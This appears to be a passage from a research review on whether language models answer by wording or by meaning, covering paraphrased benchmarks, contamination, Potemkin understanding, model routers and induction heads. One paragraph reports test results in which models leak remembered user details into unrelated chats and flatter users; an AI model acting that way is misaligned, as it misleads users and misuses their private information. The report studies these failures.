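These figures also need caution, partly because no person checked the rewordings or the scoring. When Thakur and colleagues used other language models to write and check the rewordings and score the answers, the average share of problems with a lost answer fell from 45.9% to as little as 34.0%. Qwen3-8B also scored only 48% on the original GSM8K problems, compared with 93% in Faghih and colleagues' test. Something other than wording, perhaps a limit on answer length, probably affected that result.

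### Mathematics errors that disappear

Rewording can also turn a wrong answer into a right one. Williamson and colleagues took mathematics problems that a model had failed and rewrote them in the grammar of problems the same model had solved. In one problem, Polly can throw a javelin 400 feet, or three times as far when she holds a gemstone. A dragon's flames reach 1,000 feet. How far outside the flames can she stand and still hit the dragon? The model answered 1,200 feet, the length of her throw with the gemstone. After a rewrite with shorter clauses, it correctly answered 200 feet.

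Granite-7B made the largest gain, from 50.0% to 65.5% on the MultiArith dataset. An annotator checked ten pairs of original and rewritten questions and found that every rewrite had kept the original meaning. But the researchers chose these pairs as representative, and the model had answered the rewritten question correctly in all ten, so the check is weak evidence about the other rewrites.

Williamson and colleagues attribute the recoveries to simpler, more familiar grammar, but Thakur and colleagues' results suggest that many rewordings would have helped. Mistral-7B solved 9.0% of a set of hard mathematics problems in the original wording and 46.6% in at least one wording, although most of the rewordings were not meant to simplify the problems.

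*Hallucination-R1* (2026) offers further evidence against grammatical complexity as a general explanation. It compared paraphrases of factual questions that made a small Qwen model fail with paraphrases that did not, and the two groups largely overlapped in length and grammatical depth. Short factual questions leave less room for complicated grammar than mathematics stories do, so grammatical complexity could still have an effect in mathematics stories.

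### Larger and newer models

Results for models with 7 billion parameters can't be assumed to hold for the leading models of 2026, and the studies report different trends as models improve. Cohen-Inger and colleagues found that larger open models lost more, but that GPT-5-mini lost the least among the OpenAI models. Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen3 and found that larger models gave more consistent answers, as did models that reasoned at length before answering. The two measures differ, since a model can become more consistent overall and still do slightly worse on paraphrases than on the originals.

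Two smaller tests included stronger models. *PersistBench* (2026) measures whether models misuse what they remember about a user, for example by bringing it into an unrelated conversation. On 50 items, rewording changed the failure rate for this kind of leak from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. In a related test of whether memories lead a model to flatter the user, GPT-5.2 failed 52% of the time with either wording. These results suggest that the failures don't depend on particular phrases. But Gemini's increase is only four items, and individual answers can change even when the overall rate doesn't.

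*Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) used reworded questions about a catalogue of geographical data. The rewording changed the ranking, with GPT-5.5 at 77 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 74, both ahead of the catalogue's own search system at 66. The researchers warn that Claude Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage because it wrote the paraphrases in its own style.

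Newer models have replaced all of these. Neither test's results show how many individual answers changed, and neither test covers general knowledge or mathematics, where most of the evidence on smaller models comes from.

### Four causes of a gap

A model can do worse on paraphrased benchmark questions because the original questions were in its training data, because it relies on a wording shortcut, because the paraphrases are faulty, or because its answers vary at random. Each cause needs a different control.

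| Cause | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Test items seen in training | Write new questions of the same kind and paraphrase those too | The gap appears on the old questions but not on the new ones |
| Wording shortcut | In new questions, change only the suspected cue | Answers change with the cue |
| Faulty paraphrases | Have people answer both versions, or compare their meaning | The gap disappears when the faulty pairs are removed |
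| Random variation | Run the original wording again | The second run changes about as many answers, with a similar gap |

The main alternative explanation to a shortcut is contamination, which means that test items were in the training data. A model that has memorised a question may get it wrong when it is reworded, whereas a shortcut would also affect questions the model has never seen. Memorising the original wording would explain why right answers become wrong, but not why wrong answers become right. Many answers change in each direction, which suggests that contamination is at most part of the cause.

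Passing a paraphrase test doesn't rule out contamination. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on reworded test items. The model scored 85.9% on MMLU, according to Arena, an organisation that ranks language models. Common checks for contamination, which look for shared phrases or similar embeddings, missed the reworded items.

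Outsiders can't inspect the training data of commercial models, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that probing a closed model from the outside cannot establish that it never saw a test item. Even a private benchmark may overlap with the training data if its questions come from published material. The paper gives the example of a genomics test based on published case reports.

New questions are still the best available control. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by asking them to reconstruct parts of a question that they should not be able to infer from the rest. All three succeeded much less often with newly generated questions than with questions from existing benchmarks. They still reconstructed some parts of the new questions correctly, perhaps because the answer options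 followed a pattern.

Comparing contaminated models with cleaner ones is less reliable. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) estimated contamination on a tax-law benchmark at about 90% for Gemini 3 Pro and 30% for GPT-4.1. Gemini was 94.85% accurate at judging whether a legal conclusion followed, compared with 85.66% for GPT-4.1. But Gemini is also the newer model, so it may be better at law. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing a single model's accuracy on MMLU questions that appear on the web with its accuracy on the rest. However, the questions that people copy onto websites may be easier than the others.

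Paraphrases that change the meaning of a question are easy to overlook because they usually read well. *InfiniteScienceGym* (2026) reports a manual check of 50 paraphrases from each of three models. GPT-OSS 20B kept the meaning in 96% of cases, Qwen3 4B in 78% and Gemma 3 27B in 62%, although at least 94% of each model's paraphrases were fluent.

A wording shortcut is the hardest cause to establish, because the tester needs a specific cue to test. In one of Cohen-Inger and colleagues' examples, the original question asked which option was "NOT" a characteristic of bacteria. When the paraphrase asked which one "fails to represent" a defining trait, Qwen3-14B chose a true trait. They suggest that the model relied on the word "NOT" as its cue to pick the exception, which is plausible, but a single error can't confirm it. A better test would replace only the negation in many new questions, much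 as the five-version test separated grammar from meaning.

### Potemkin understanding

A model could answer every wording of a question correctly and still be unable to use the concept. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, asked models to define a concept and then apply it. They named the failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to look real. In their opening example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. It then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme and, when asked, answered that it didn't.

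The study tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, a model had to judge examples, write an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit the concept.

Mancoridis and colleagues report failure rates of 0.55 for judging, 0.40 for writing and 0.40 for editing. They doubled the judging rate to make 1 correspond to guessing, so the models misjudged about 28% of the examples. The other two figures are ordinary error rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model at writing examples, failed 23% of the time, and Qwen2-VL, the worst, failed 62%.

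They use these results to question what a benchmark can show. Exams work for people, they argue, because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will reveal the mistake when defining it. Let *f* be an interpretation of a concept, which classifies every possible example as valid or invalid, let *f*\* be the correct one, and let *F*ₕ be the set of interpretations that people might hold. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every *f* in *F*ₕ,

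*f*(*x*) = *f*\*(*x*) for all *x* in *S* implies *f* = *f*\*.

Only a person who understands the concept can answer all the questions in *S* correctly. If a model's interpretation can fall outside *F*ₕ, the model might answer them all correctly and still have the concept wrong. Its score would still predict how well it does on similar exam questions, but would no longer show that it can use the concept elsewhere.

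The argument depends on whether people who can define a concept correctly can also apply it. Students can memorise a definition without being able to apply it, and Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks as the models. To address the concern that a single definition is too little evidence, they also required a model to judge several examples correctly, but its performance on ten further examples improved only modestly. This strengthens the case that the models' knowledge was patchy, but without a human comparison it can't show that people fail less often or in different ways.

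Some failures may have causes other than misunderstanding. Writing a poem to a strict form takes skill as well as knowledge of the form. Experts labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum for psychological biases, and deciding whether a post shows a particular bias is partly a matter of judgment. The failures also don't establish that a model relies on a wording shortcut. It may have learned the usual wording of a definition without the concept, or it may have the concept but apply it unreliably.

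Mancoridis and colleagues also tested whether models apply concepts consistently. Each model wrote an example, or a deliberate non-example, of a concept and later classified it. Halving the reported rates, which were doubled in the same way, shows that the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. More consistent models did not always use concepts better. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself less often than DeepSeek-V3 but failed more of the editing tasks (52% against 36%).

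In a final test, models wrote new questions related to MMLU questions they had answered correctly, then answered them and graded the answers. To catch models that approve everything, the test also had them write and grade slightly wrong answers. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones. The paper doubles this rate to 0.62 and calls the result a lower bound on potemkin understanding. It argues that an unexpected grade means either the answer or the grade is wrong, and that the test misses cases where both are. In one case, Claude correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. This is an error, but it could be a slip in counting generations. The 31% is a lower bound only if every such slip counts as a failure to understand the concept.

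## Routers that choose a model by wording or by concept

A model that applies a concept unreliably can still be useful if a router sends the queries the model would get wrong to a better one. The router may predict which queries those are from what they ask for, or from features that only correlate with difficulty in its training data.

### Nearest-neighbour routing

Varshney, Surla and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Router*, gave 14,469 questions to nine models, from GPT OSS 20B to Claude Opus 4.6. All nine models answered 52.5% of the questions correctly, and no model answered another 12.8% correctly. A router's choice of model could therefore affect accuracy only on the remaining 34.7%. On questions that every model answers correctly, a router can only save money.

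Their router gives each model a score,

*s* = λ*p* − (1 − λ)*c*,

and picks the highest. Here *p* is the estimated probability that the model will answer correctly, and *c* is its expected cost, scaled so that 0 is cheap and 1 is expensive. The developer sets λ between 0 and 1 according to how much accuracy matters.

A simple way to estimate *p* is nearest-neighbour routing. The router stores embeddings of past queries and each model's results on them. For a new query, it finds the *k* most similar stored queries and averages each model's results on those. In this invented example, *k* is 3, the small model costs 0 and the large one costs 1. The new query is "A train leaves at 3:40 and arrives at 5:15. How long is the journey?"

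| Stored query | Similarity | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bus leaves at 9:10 and arrives at 11:45. How long is the trip? | 0.91 | right | right |
| A train covers 90 miles in two hours. How fast is it? | 0.84 | right | right |
| Two trains set off towards each other at 3:00. When do they meet? | 0.82 | wrong | right |

The estimates are 2/3 for the small model and 1 for the large one, so the scores are 2λ/3 and 2λ − 1. The router picks the large model if λ is above 0.75.

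Suppose the user instead writes "How much time passes between 3:40 and 5:15?" Because the question no longer mentions a train, the third neighbour might be a question about clocks that both models got right. Both estimates would then be 1, and the router would pick the small model for any λ below 1. The arithmetic is the same, but the router makes a different choice, which is probably better in this case.

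### The shuffled control

A router that sends 40% of queries to a strong model and the rest to a weak one will usually do better than the weak model alone, even if it chooses at random. To find out whether the router's choices matter, a tester can compare it with a shuffled control, which sends the same number of queries to each model but picks them at random. Both use the same mix of models at a similar cost, so any advantage the router has must come from matching queries to models.

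LiteLLM's *Auto Routing Benchmark* applied this control to the company's own routers, using 300 prompts and three Gemini models. One router scores a prompt's complexity by fixed rules that emphasise features such as code and phrases asking for reasoning. The other, a semantic router, compares the prompt's embedding with examples, as the greeting routers do, and uses the strongest model if no example is close enough. A judge model compared each answer with the strongest model's, counting a tie as half a win, so a win rate of 50% means equal quality. Ninety of the prompts also had answers that a program could check.

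| Strategy | Win rate | Correct out of 90 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model only | 50.0% | 82 | $9.32 |
| Semantic router, threshold 0.3 | 48.2% | 82 | $4.89 |
| Semantic router, threshold 0.2 | 46.8% | 82 | $3.89 |
| Cheapest model only | 43.7% | 81 | $0.25 |
| Rule-based router, tuned | 41.5% | 71 | $3.89 |
| Shuffled control | 39.2% | 68 | $3.78 |

The rule-based router beat the control by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 4.8, so its choices may have added nothing. It also did worse than the cheapest model alone and cost about 16 times as much. Its score reflected the type of prompt but not the difficulty. It sent 97% of chat prompts to the cheapest model, which gave a good enough answer to only half of them, and 97% of code prompts to the middle model, which was worse than the cheapest one.

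The semantic router beat the control by 7.7 points at the lower threshold and 9.0 at the higher one, and LiteLLM concludes that semantic routing added measurable value. However, the control copied the rule-based router's mix, including its heavy use of the poor middle model. A fair control for the semantic router would copy the semantic router's own mix. At the lower threshold, it sent 38% of prompts to the strongest model. If the rest went to the cheapest, which fits the total cost, a random assignment would be expected to score

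0.38 × 50.0% + 0.62 × 43.7% ≈ 46.1%.

The router scored 46.8%. At the higher threshold, it sent 52% of prompts to the strongest model and scored 48.2%, while the same calculation gives 47.0%. The advantage shrinks to about one point, which is too small to distinguish from chance with 300 prompts. The semantic router was better mainly because it avoided the middle model.

Some routers don't need this control because they are clearly more accurate than every model they choose from. A random mix of those models can't be expected to beat the best one, so these routers must be making useful choices.

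### Counting digits and capital letters

Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Without Embeddings*, built RegexRoute, a router that relies almost entirely on surface form. It turns each query into 128 numbers, nearly all of them counts of matches to regular expressions (search patterns such as "any digit" or "a capital letter followed by lowercase letters").

To find useful patterns, Lu and colleagues started with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks down a model's hidden states into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They used one for the model Gemma-2-2B and sorted its 16,384 features into 128 groups, putting together features that tended to be active in the same documents. Claude Opus 5 then wrote patterns for each group and revised them to match the group's activity more closely. It was instructed not to use ordinary content words, so no pattern can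 look for "chemistry" or "law", although some look for programming keywords such as "import". The 128 patterns include duplicates. Five count capitalised words in exactly the same way, and three count digits.

A set of decision trees learned to predict each model's score from these counts. Across four routing benchmarks, the router picked a model with a correct answer 76.43% of the time on average. The best of ten routers based on embeddings scored 76.41%, and the best single model 73.50%. With only 32 patterns, the router still scored 76.06%. The accuracy of embedding-based routing stayed between 76.3% and 76.5% as the embedding model grew from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The patterns did worse with nearest-neighbour routing, scoring 75.01% compared with 76.04% for embeddings from Qwen2.5-0.5B.

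These results may mean that surface cues are enough for routing. A query full of mathematical notation is probably about mathematics, and some models are better at mathematics than others. A less favourable reading is that the router has learned to recognise the source of each question. Routing benchmarks combine many older datasets, each with its own format, so a router could identify the dataset and choose whichever model did best on it in training, without estimating the difficulty of the individual question.

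To prevent an obvious version of this shortcut, Lu and colleagues removed template text from the questions in two benchmarks before training any of the routers. In EmbedLLM, every MMLU question begins with a sentence naming its subject, and in the other benchmark, the multiple-choice questions all end with the same instruction to put the answer in a box. They also put each EmbedLLM question on a single line.

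The queries' source datasets remained recognisable. For each test query, Lu and colleagues found the 20 others that the trees treated most similarly. About 68% of these came from the same dataset as the query, compared with 18% for random pairs. They were only somewhat more alike in which models answered them well (65% against 58%). The figures were almost the same with embeddings from Qwen2.5-0.5B, so the less favourable reading could apply to ordinary embedding routers too.

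A router given only the name of the dataset would help settle the matter. If it also scored about 76%, the other information in the queries would be adding little. Another test would be to leave whole datasets out of the training data. The two readings overlap, since real questions about mathematics also contain mathematical notation. But other cues, such as the typical length of one dataset's questions, may be useless outside the benchmark.

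### Rewording the query

Lu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the test queries in four ways, but did not retrain the routers. The table shows the results for full paraphrases, averaged over the four benchmarks. The last column shows how much of each router's lead over the best single model (73.50%) remained.

| Input to the router | Original queries | Paraphrases | Share of lead kept |
|---|---|---|---|
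| 128 patterns | 76.43% | 74.92% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B embeddings | 76.33% | 75.18% | 59% |
| ModernBERT-large embeddings | 75.91% | 74.81% | 54% |
| GTE-base embeddings | 75.09% | 74.72% | 77% |
| MPNet-base embeddings | 74.96% | 74.63% | 77% |

The loss of 1.5 points is half of what the pattern-based router had gained. The last two embedding models, whose developers trained them to place sentences with similar meanings close together, started with a smaller lead but kept more of it. Lu and colleagues emphasise that their router had the highest average over all four kinds of rewriting. That is largely because misspellings did not affect it at all.

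The paraphrases are also a fairly mild test. The language model that wrote them had to preserve every answer option, so a multiple-choice question still looked like one. Routing can also change without affecting accuracy, when the router switches between two models that both answer correctly.

Huot, Kaisers and Lapata (2026), in *When is Routing Meaningful?*, measured the routing decisions directly. For a query *q* with rewritten versions *q*₁ to *q*ₙ, their robustness score is

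ρ = (number of *q*ᵢ that go to the same model as *q*) / *n*,

averaged over all queries. A router that always picks the same model scores 1, and one that picks at random from *N* models scores 1/*N* on average. They used five kinds of rewriting: typos, synonyms, changed grammar, full paraphrases, and the addition of an irrelevant sentence such as "The weather is nice today."

They compared nearest-neighbour routers with a prompted router, a language model (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) that reads a list of the available models with four example queries for each and names the most suitable model. On EmbedLLM's 112 models, nearest-neighbour routing with ten neighbours was 65% accurate, compared with 43% for random choice and 97% for a perfect router. Most of the models were redundant, since accuracy was still 65% with only nine models, chosen for their accuracy and for how much they differed.

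Huot and colleagues then replaced the real models with imaginary specialists. One pool had 15, each assigned one subject, such as law or physics. A specialist answered every question in its subject correctly and all others incorrectly, so the router had to identify the subject. Nearest-neighbour routers did well on the original questions, but their accuracy fell almost to chance on the rewritten ones. The prompted router was less accurate than the ten-neighbour router on the original questions, but its accuracy fell by less than five points on the rewritten ones.

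The drop is far larger than any that Lu and colleagues found, partly because the wrong specialist always fails. Real models overlap in what they can do, so choosing the wrong one often does no harm. Huot and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may be weaker with real models.

The presence of specialist models doesn't explain why the routers' decisions changed. A router that followed wording should be affected more by a paraphrase than by a typo. On a second benchmark, RouterBench, every router was about equally robust to all five kinds of rewriting, and Huot and colleagues infer that the routers don't depend on surface features. But the rewrites may also have changed something else, such as the template. If the EmbedLLM questions still had the opening sentences that Lu and colleagues removed, which name the subject, a nearest-neighbour router could use them to find the right specialist,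 and might choose wrongly when a rewrite altered or dropped them. Rewriting the question while leaving the template unchanged would test this.

The prompted router was also less stable than one would expect from its accuracy. On RouterBench's 11 models, its robustness ranged from 0.589 for paraphrases to 0.617 for changed grammar, so it sent about four in ten rewritten queries to a different model. With four models chosen to be as different as possible, its robustness ranged from 0.663 to 0.744. These scores are far above chance (0.09 and 0.25), and many of the switches may have been harmless. The test may also favor the prompted router slightly, because Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite both routed the queries and wrote the rewrites.

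### Queries from new datasets

Lv, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Query Memorization*, argue that routers fall into a "memorization trap", relying on the surface of their training queries instead of learning what each query requires. Their alternative, DecoR, still looks up similar past queries, but compares them mainly by the abilities they call for. It works in four steps:

1. A small language model describes the query by the skills and knowledge it needs and its difficulty on a four-level scale.
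2. The router looks for past queries with similar descriptions. It calculates the overlap in skills and in knowledge (shared labels divided by all distinct labels), adds the two, and reduces the sum if the past query was easier.
3. It ranks the remaining queries by embedding, using both the text and the description, and a second small model decides which of the top three are relevant.
4. It chooses the model with the best balance of accuracy and cost on the relevant queries. If there are none, it falls back on a fixed strong model.

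Lv and colleagues tested eight models on new questions from four datasets used to train the router, and on three others covering competition mathematics, programming and conversation. Costs are multiples of the cheapest model's cost.

| Strategy | Familiar datasets | Cost | New datasets | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 84.18% | 4.4 | 82.47% | 4.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 86.60% | 2.0 | 81.53% | 1.4 |
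| DecoR, falling back on DeepSeek-V3.1 | 89.35% | 2.1 | 86.49% | 5.0 |
| DecoR, falling back on gpt-oss-120b | 89.13% | 1.9 | 83.67% | 3.3 |
| Gemma-3-27b only | 83.79% | 2.4 | 83.25% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3-235B only | 90.60% | 5.0 | 87.84% | 6.4 |

On the new datasets, the nearest-neighbour router did worse than random choice, but it also cost less than a third as much because it mostly chose cheap models. Gemma-3-27b alone was both cheaper and more accurate than the router, which is stronger evidence of the trap.

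DecoR's result on the new datasets depends heavily on the fallback model. With gpt-oss-120b instead of DeepSeek-V3.1, accuracy dropped by almost three points, to about the level of the best competing routers. As in the shuffled control, DecoR can be compared with random routing. Sending a random 73% of the new queries to Qwen3-235B and the rest to Gemma-3-27b would cost about the same as the better version of DecoR and score about 86.6%. This comparison slightly favors the random mix, because its two models were picked with hindsight. Still, it gives no sign that DecoR matched unfamiliar queries to models better than chance.

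Matching descriptions helped on familiar datasets. At DecoR's cost of 2.1, a random mix of the cheapest model and gpt-oss-120b would score about 86.6%, almost three points less than DecoR. When Lv and colleagues removed the matching step, accuracy fell by 3.6 to 5.3 points on the three datasets they checked.

Neither result shows that the descriptions are independent of wording. The new datasets contain different tasks, not rewordings of the same requests. The model that writes the descriptions can also make up its own labels, which the router compares as text. If it labels one query "arithmetic" and a similar one "basic math", the router finds no shared skill, so its choice still depends on wording, now that of the labels.

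### Grouping by language or by topic

A router can follow the language of a query instead of its subject. Pichlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *What the Router Sees Matters*, studied this with 70,000 examples in several languages. The examples included medical exam questions in English and Chinese, general questions in Korean, and requests that call a software function. The researchers turned each example into a list of numbers, grouped the lists into eight clusters and trained a separate add-on for the model Llama-3.1-8B on each cluster. The router sent each new query to the add-on for the nearest cluster.

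When Pichlmeier and colleagues clustered requests by averaging the model's hidden states over all tokens, most clusters contained a single language. A request for a weather forecast could end up with a request for a flight because they shared a language. Pichlmeier and colleagues then trained a small network to compress the hidden states so that each request's compressed version resembled that of its answer. Two requests in different languages that call the same function have similar answers, so this training brings them closer together. The resulting clusters mixed languages and followed topics more closely, for example separating travel from entertainment.

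The change made almost no difference to average accuracy, which was 0.65 or 0.66 with either method, compared with 0.67 for a separate embedding model and 0.63 for a single add-on trained on everything. Grouping by language was therefore not a harmful shortcut here. Each add-on had learned from whatever its cluster contained, so the one for Korean could answer Korean questions on many topics.

However, Pichlmeier and colleagues drew their test queries from the same seven datasets as their training queries. Those datasets had medical questions in English and Chinese but not in Korean. A medical question in Korean would test whether the clusters matter, because a router that groups by language would probably send it to an add-on with little medical training.

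### Routing on named concepts

Štorek, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Routesplain*, built a router for software questions that predicts named concepts and chooses a model from those alone, a design known as a concept bottleneck. If *x* is the embedding of a query, the router computes

*f*(*x*) = *g*(*h*(*x*)).

The network *h* predicts the concepts, and *g* uses them to estimate how likely each language model is to answer correctly. Štorek and colleagues trained the two separately and gave *g* the true concepts during training, so *g* could not learn to exploit quirks in *h*'s predictions. The concepts are the task, the natural language, the programming language, the domain (such as cryptography), the software libraries needed, and three measures of complexity. A user can inspect the predicted concepts and correct mistakes before the router chooses a model.

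The test data had 38,685 examples from eight tasks. Four involved writing or repairing Python code, and two involved predicting a program's input or output. The other two were answering computer-science questions in 29 natural languages and completing code in 24 programming languages. The 16 models came from the GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o-series, Grok and Llama families, and newer models have replaced them. Running all the examples cost $558 with o1 and $4 with GPT-4.1 nano.

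With a small penalty for cost, Routesplain answered 62.1% of the test queries correctly, 8.5 points more than GPT-4.1, at 39% lower cost. With a much larger penalty, it answered 54.0% correctly, still slightly more than o1, the best single model, at less than a fiftieth of o1's cost. Choosing a model for each query was therefore more accurate than using any one model for all of them.

Routesplain outperformed two routers that do not use concepts, a nearest-neighbour router and EmbedLLM's own router, at any given cost. The strongest competitor was an ordinary neural network that chose a model directly from the same embedding. Štorek and colleagues compared this network with Routesplain at about 20 settings of the cost penalty. The network was significantly more accurate at three settings and Routesplain at one, with no clear difference at the rest. Requiring the router to use concepts therefore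 did little harm to accuracy but did not improve it.

Unlike the other concepts, complexity is defined by how the models performed. A person can see that a query is about PHP, but its "complexity" is the share of the 16 models that failed on it, with separate figures for reasoning and non-reasoning models. When Štorek and colleagues replaced the predicted complexity with the true values, accuracy rose from 62.3% to 66.3%, and they conclude that predicting complexity is the main bottleneck. But the true values already contain much of the information needed to choose a model. If most reasoning models succeeded on a query and most others failed, the router should pick a reasoning model. No router could have that information in advance, so the four-point gain is best read as an upper limit on what better complexity predictions could add.

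Correcting errors in the predicted programming language made no difference. But when Štorek and colleagues removed programming language as a concept and retrained the router, accuracy fell to 60.4%, compared with 61.5% when they removed complexity. Removing the task had no effect.

### Changing the language concept

To see how *g* uses the programming language, Štorek and colleagues made up 1,000 sets of concepts for each of five pairs of languages, such as PHP and Rust. Every set described a code-completion task in English with no special libraries and a random level of complexity. Changing only the programming language raised the probability of choosing one of the three best models for the new language by an average of 37 percentage points. The router favored Llama models for PHP and the o-series for Rust.

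These preferences match the test data, where all the Llama models scored above 93% on PHP. But some of the differences may come from the benchmark. Grok 3 mini scored 52 points higher than the larger Grok 3 on Java. A gap that large between related models may reflect how they formatted their answers more than how well they know Java. If so, the router has learned to avoid a formatting problem that could disappear in a product that handles the answers differently.

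The experiment started from concepts and used no queries, so it tested *g* but not *h*. It shows that the router acts on the language it has identified, but not how it identifies the language. The network *h* works from an embedding and could be responding only to the word "PHP". None of the main experiments reworded a query. Štorek and colleagues also compared the routers by overall accuracy and cost, so their results don't show which queries Routesplain and the ordinary network would send to different models.

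A rewording test would take fairly little compute, because *h* can be checked without running any of the 16 models. A tester could give *h* PHP code that doesn't name the language and see whether it still predicts PHP. The prompt "Rewrite this PHP script in Rust" would be a suitable lexical distractor, because it mentions PHP but the answer has to be in Rust. If *h* predicted PHP, the router would probably choose a Llama model over the o-series models that did well on Rust.

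### Hidden states from reading the prompt

Before a language model writes its first word, it processes the whole prompt in a step called prefill. Varshney and colleagues at Nvidia use the hidden states from this step for routing. *Scout Before You Route* (2026) also uses a small model's prefill to predict success, as well as the number of tokens.

Varshney and colleagues call the model that reads the prompt the encoder. It can differ from the models that might answer the prompt, so an open model can predict whether a closed one such as Claude will succeed. They take the encoder's hidden state at the last token of the prompt, since only that position can draw on all the others. They look for a layer where the states for questions a model gets right are well separated from those for questions it gets wrong. A small network then estimates the probability that each available model will answer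 correctly, for all the models at once.

They scored these estimates by AUC, the probability that a question the model answers correctly gets a higher estimate than one it answers incorrectly. Guessing gives 0.5. The table compares their router with one that has a similar shared network but uses a text embedding. The accuracy figures are for routers that ignore cost.

| Models to choose from | AUC, hidden states | AUC, text embedding | Accuracy, hidden states | Accuracy, text embedding |
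|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 large | 0.856 | 0.804 | 76.1% | 73.5% |
| 20 small | 0.826 | 0.760 | 75.3% | 73.9% |
| 9 of mixed size | 0.882 | 0.807 | 83.4% | 83.0% |

The hidden states gave clearly better estimates, but accuracy improved less, by only 0.3 points for the mixed pool. Better estimates don't help when the router would have chosen a successful model anyway. At its best, the router closed 46% of the gap between the best single model and a perfect router, and cost 74% less than the most expensive model.

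A router can reach a high AUC without judging individual questions. Suppose a test combines equal numbers of questions from an easy benchmark, where a model scores 95%, and a hard one, where it scores 20%. A router that recognises only the benchmark would give every question from the easy one the same high estimate and every question from the hard one the same low estimate, and its AUC would be about 0.88. The mixed pool is similar, because it combines questions from MMLU-Pro, the programming test LiveCodeBench and the much harder Humanity's Last Exam, and uses the same three sources for training and testing. But the text-based router could also recognise the benchmark, so the advantage of the hidden states probably has another cause.

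Large encoders seem to add information about how difficult a question is in general, more than about a particular model's weaknesses. Qwen3.5-122B was the best encoder for all 11 large models, including closed ones from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In several cases, Varshney and colleagues found that another model's hidden states predicted a model's success better than its own did. Lu and colleagues gained almost nothing from larger encoders, but they used an older family of Qwen models and removed the templates, so the two results are hard to compare. Running both kinds of router on the same questions, with the templates removed and each question worded in several ways, would show whether the estimates of difficulty hold when the wording changes.

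## Word matching and concept matching inside a language model

A router that reads hidden states could be responding to wording or to meaning. Researchers can find out which one a model uses for a given task by altering its internal computation and seeing how the output changes.

### Copying tokens and copying words

An attention head is a component that moves information between positions in a text. At each token, it assigns a weight to every token so far and adds information from the most heavily weighted ones to the current hidden state. A model with 7 billion parameters can have about a thousand heads.

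Some attention heads perform induction, which means they find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. Suppose a text contains the word "waxwing", which the model splits into "w", "ax" and "wing". When "w" appears again, an induction head gives most weight to the token that followed the first "w" and raises the probability of "ax". It can find that token because a head in an earlier layer has recorded in each hidden state which token came before. Induction also works on random strings, so it doesn't depend on what the text means.

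Copying single tokens can't explain how a model translates, since a word and its translation usually consist of different tokens. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of head, the concept induction head, which copies a whole word or name at once. A concept here is the meaning of one word or name, which is much narrower than a concept like "the user is greeting".

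They found the heads by patching, which means taking a component's output from one run of the model and inserting it into another:

1. The first prompt contained a string of random tokens followed by a name. The string then appeared again, followed by only the first token of the name.
2. The second prompt had the same ending but different tokens in the first half, so it contained nothing useful to copy.
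3. The researchers took one head's output from the first run, at the last random token before the name was due to reappear, and inserted it at the same place in the second run.
4. They measured how much this raised the probability of the name's second token.

If *c*₂ is the second token, a head's concept score is the average over 1,024 names of

P(*c*₂ with the inserted output) − P(*c*₂ without it).

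If "waxwing" replaces the name, the next token is "w" and *c*₂ is "ax". A head that copies only the next token should make "w" more likely. A head that also makes "ax" more likely one step later probably carries more of the word. To find token-copying heads, Feucht and colleagues replaced the names with random tokens and measured the probability of the first random token.

Few heads scored highly on both measures. The concept heads were not just copying several tokens ahead, because the largest effect on a second random token was at most a third of the largest effect on the second token of a name. The two kinds of head also attended to different positions. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", split into "window", "p" and "ane", token heads in Llama-2-7b focused on "window" and concept heads on "ane". Earlier research had found that models tend to store a word's meaning at its last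 token.

### Removing the token heads

Feucht and colleagues then disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing their outputs with averages from ordinary text. The model saw a list of ten words and had to continue a second list, which contained the same words, their translations, their synonyms or their antonyms. The table gives the results for Llama-2-7b.

| Task | Without concept heads | Without token heads |
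|---|---|---|
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | accuracy falls | little change |
| Copying English words | little change | little change |
| Copying random tokens | little change | fails |

The model could still copy English words with either its token heads or its concept heads disabled, because it could copy them by either route. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, except that disabling concept heads in OLMo also made it worse at copying random tokens. In Pythia-6.9b, disabling token heads made translation worse as well. Pythia was trained on much less text, and the researchers suggest that its two kinds of head may not have fully separated.

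With 32 token heads disabled, the models began to paraphrase text they were supposed to copy. In one sentence, Llama-2-7b changed "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". Llama-3-8b replaced a loop in a computer program with a shorter expression that did the same job. Feucht and colleagues compare this to deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that led one patient to read "canary" as "parrot".

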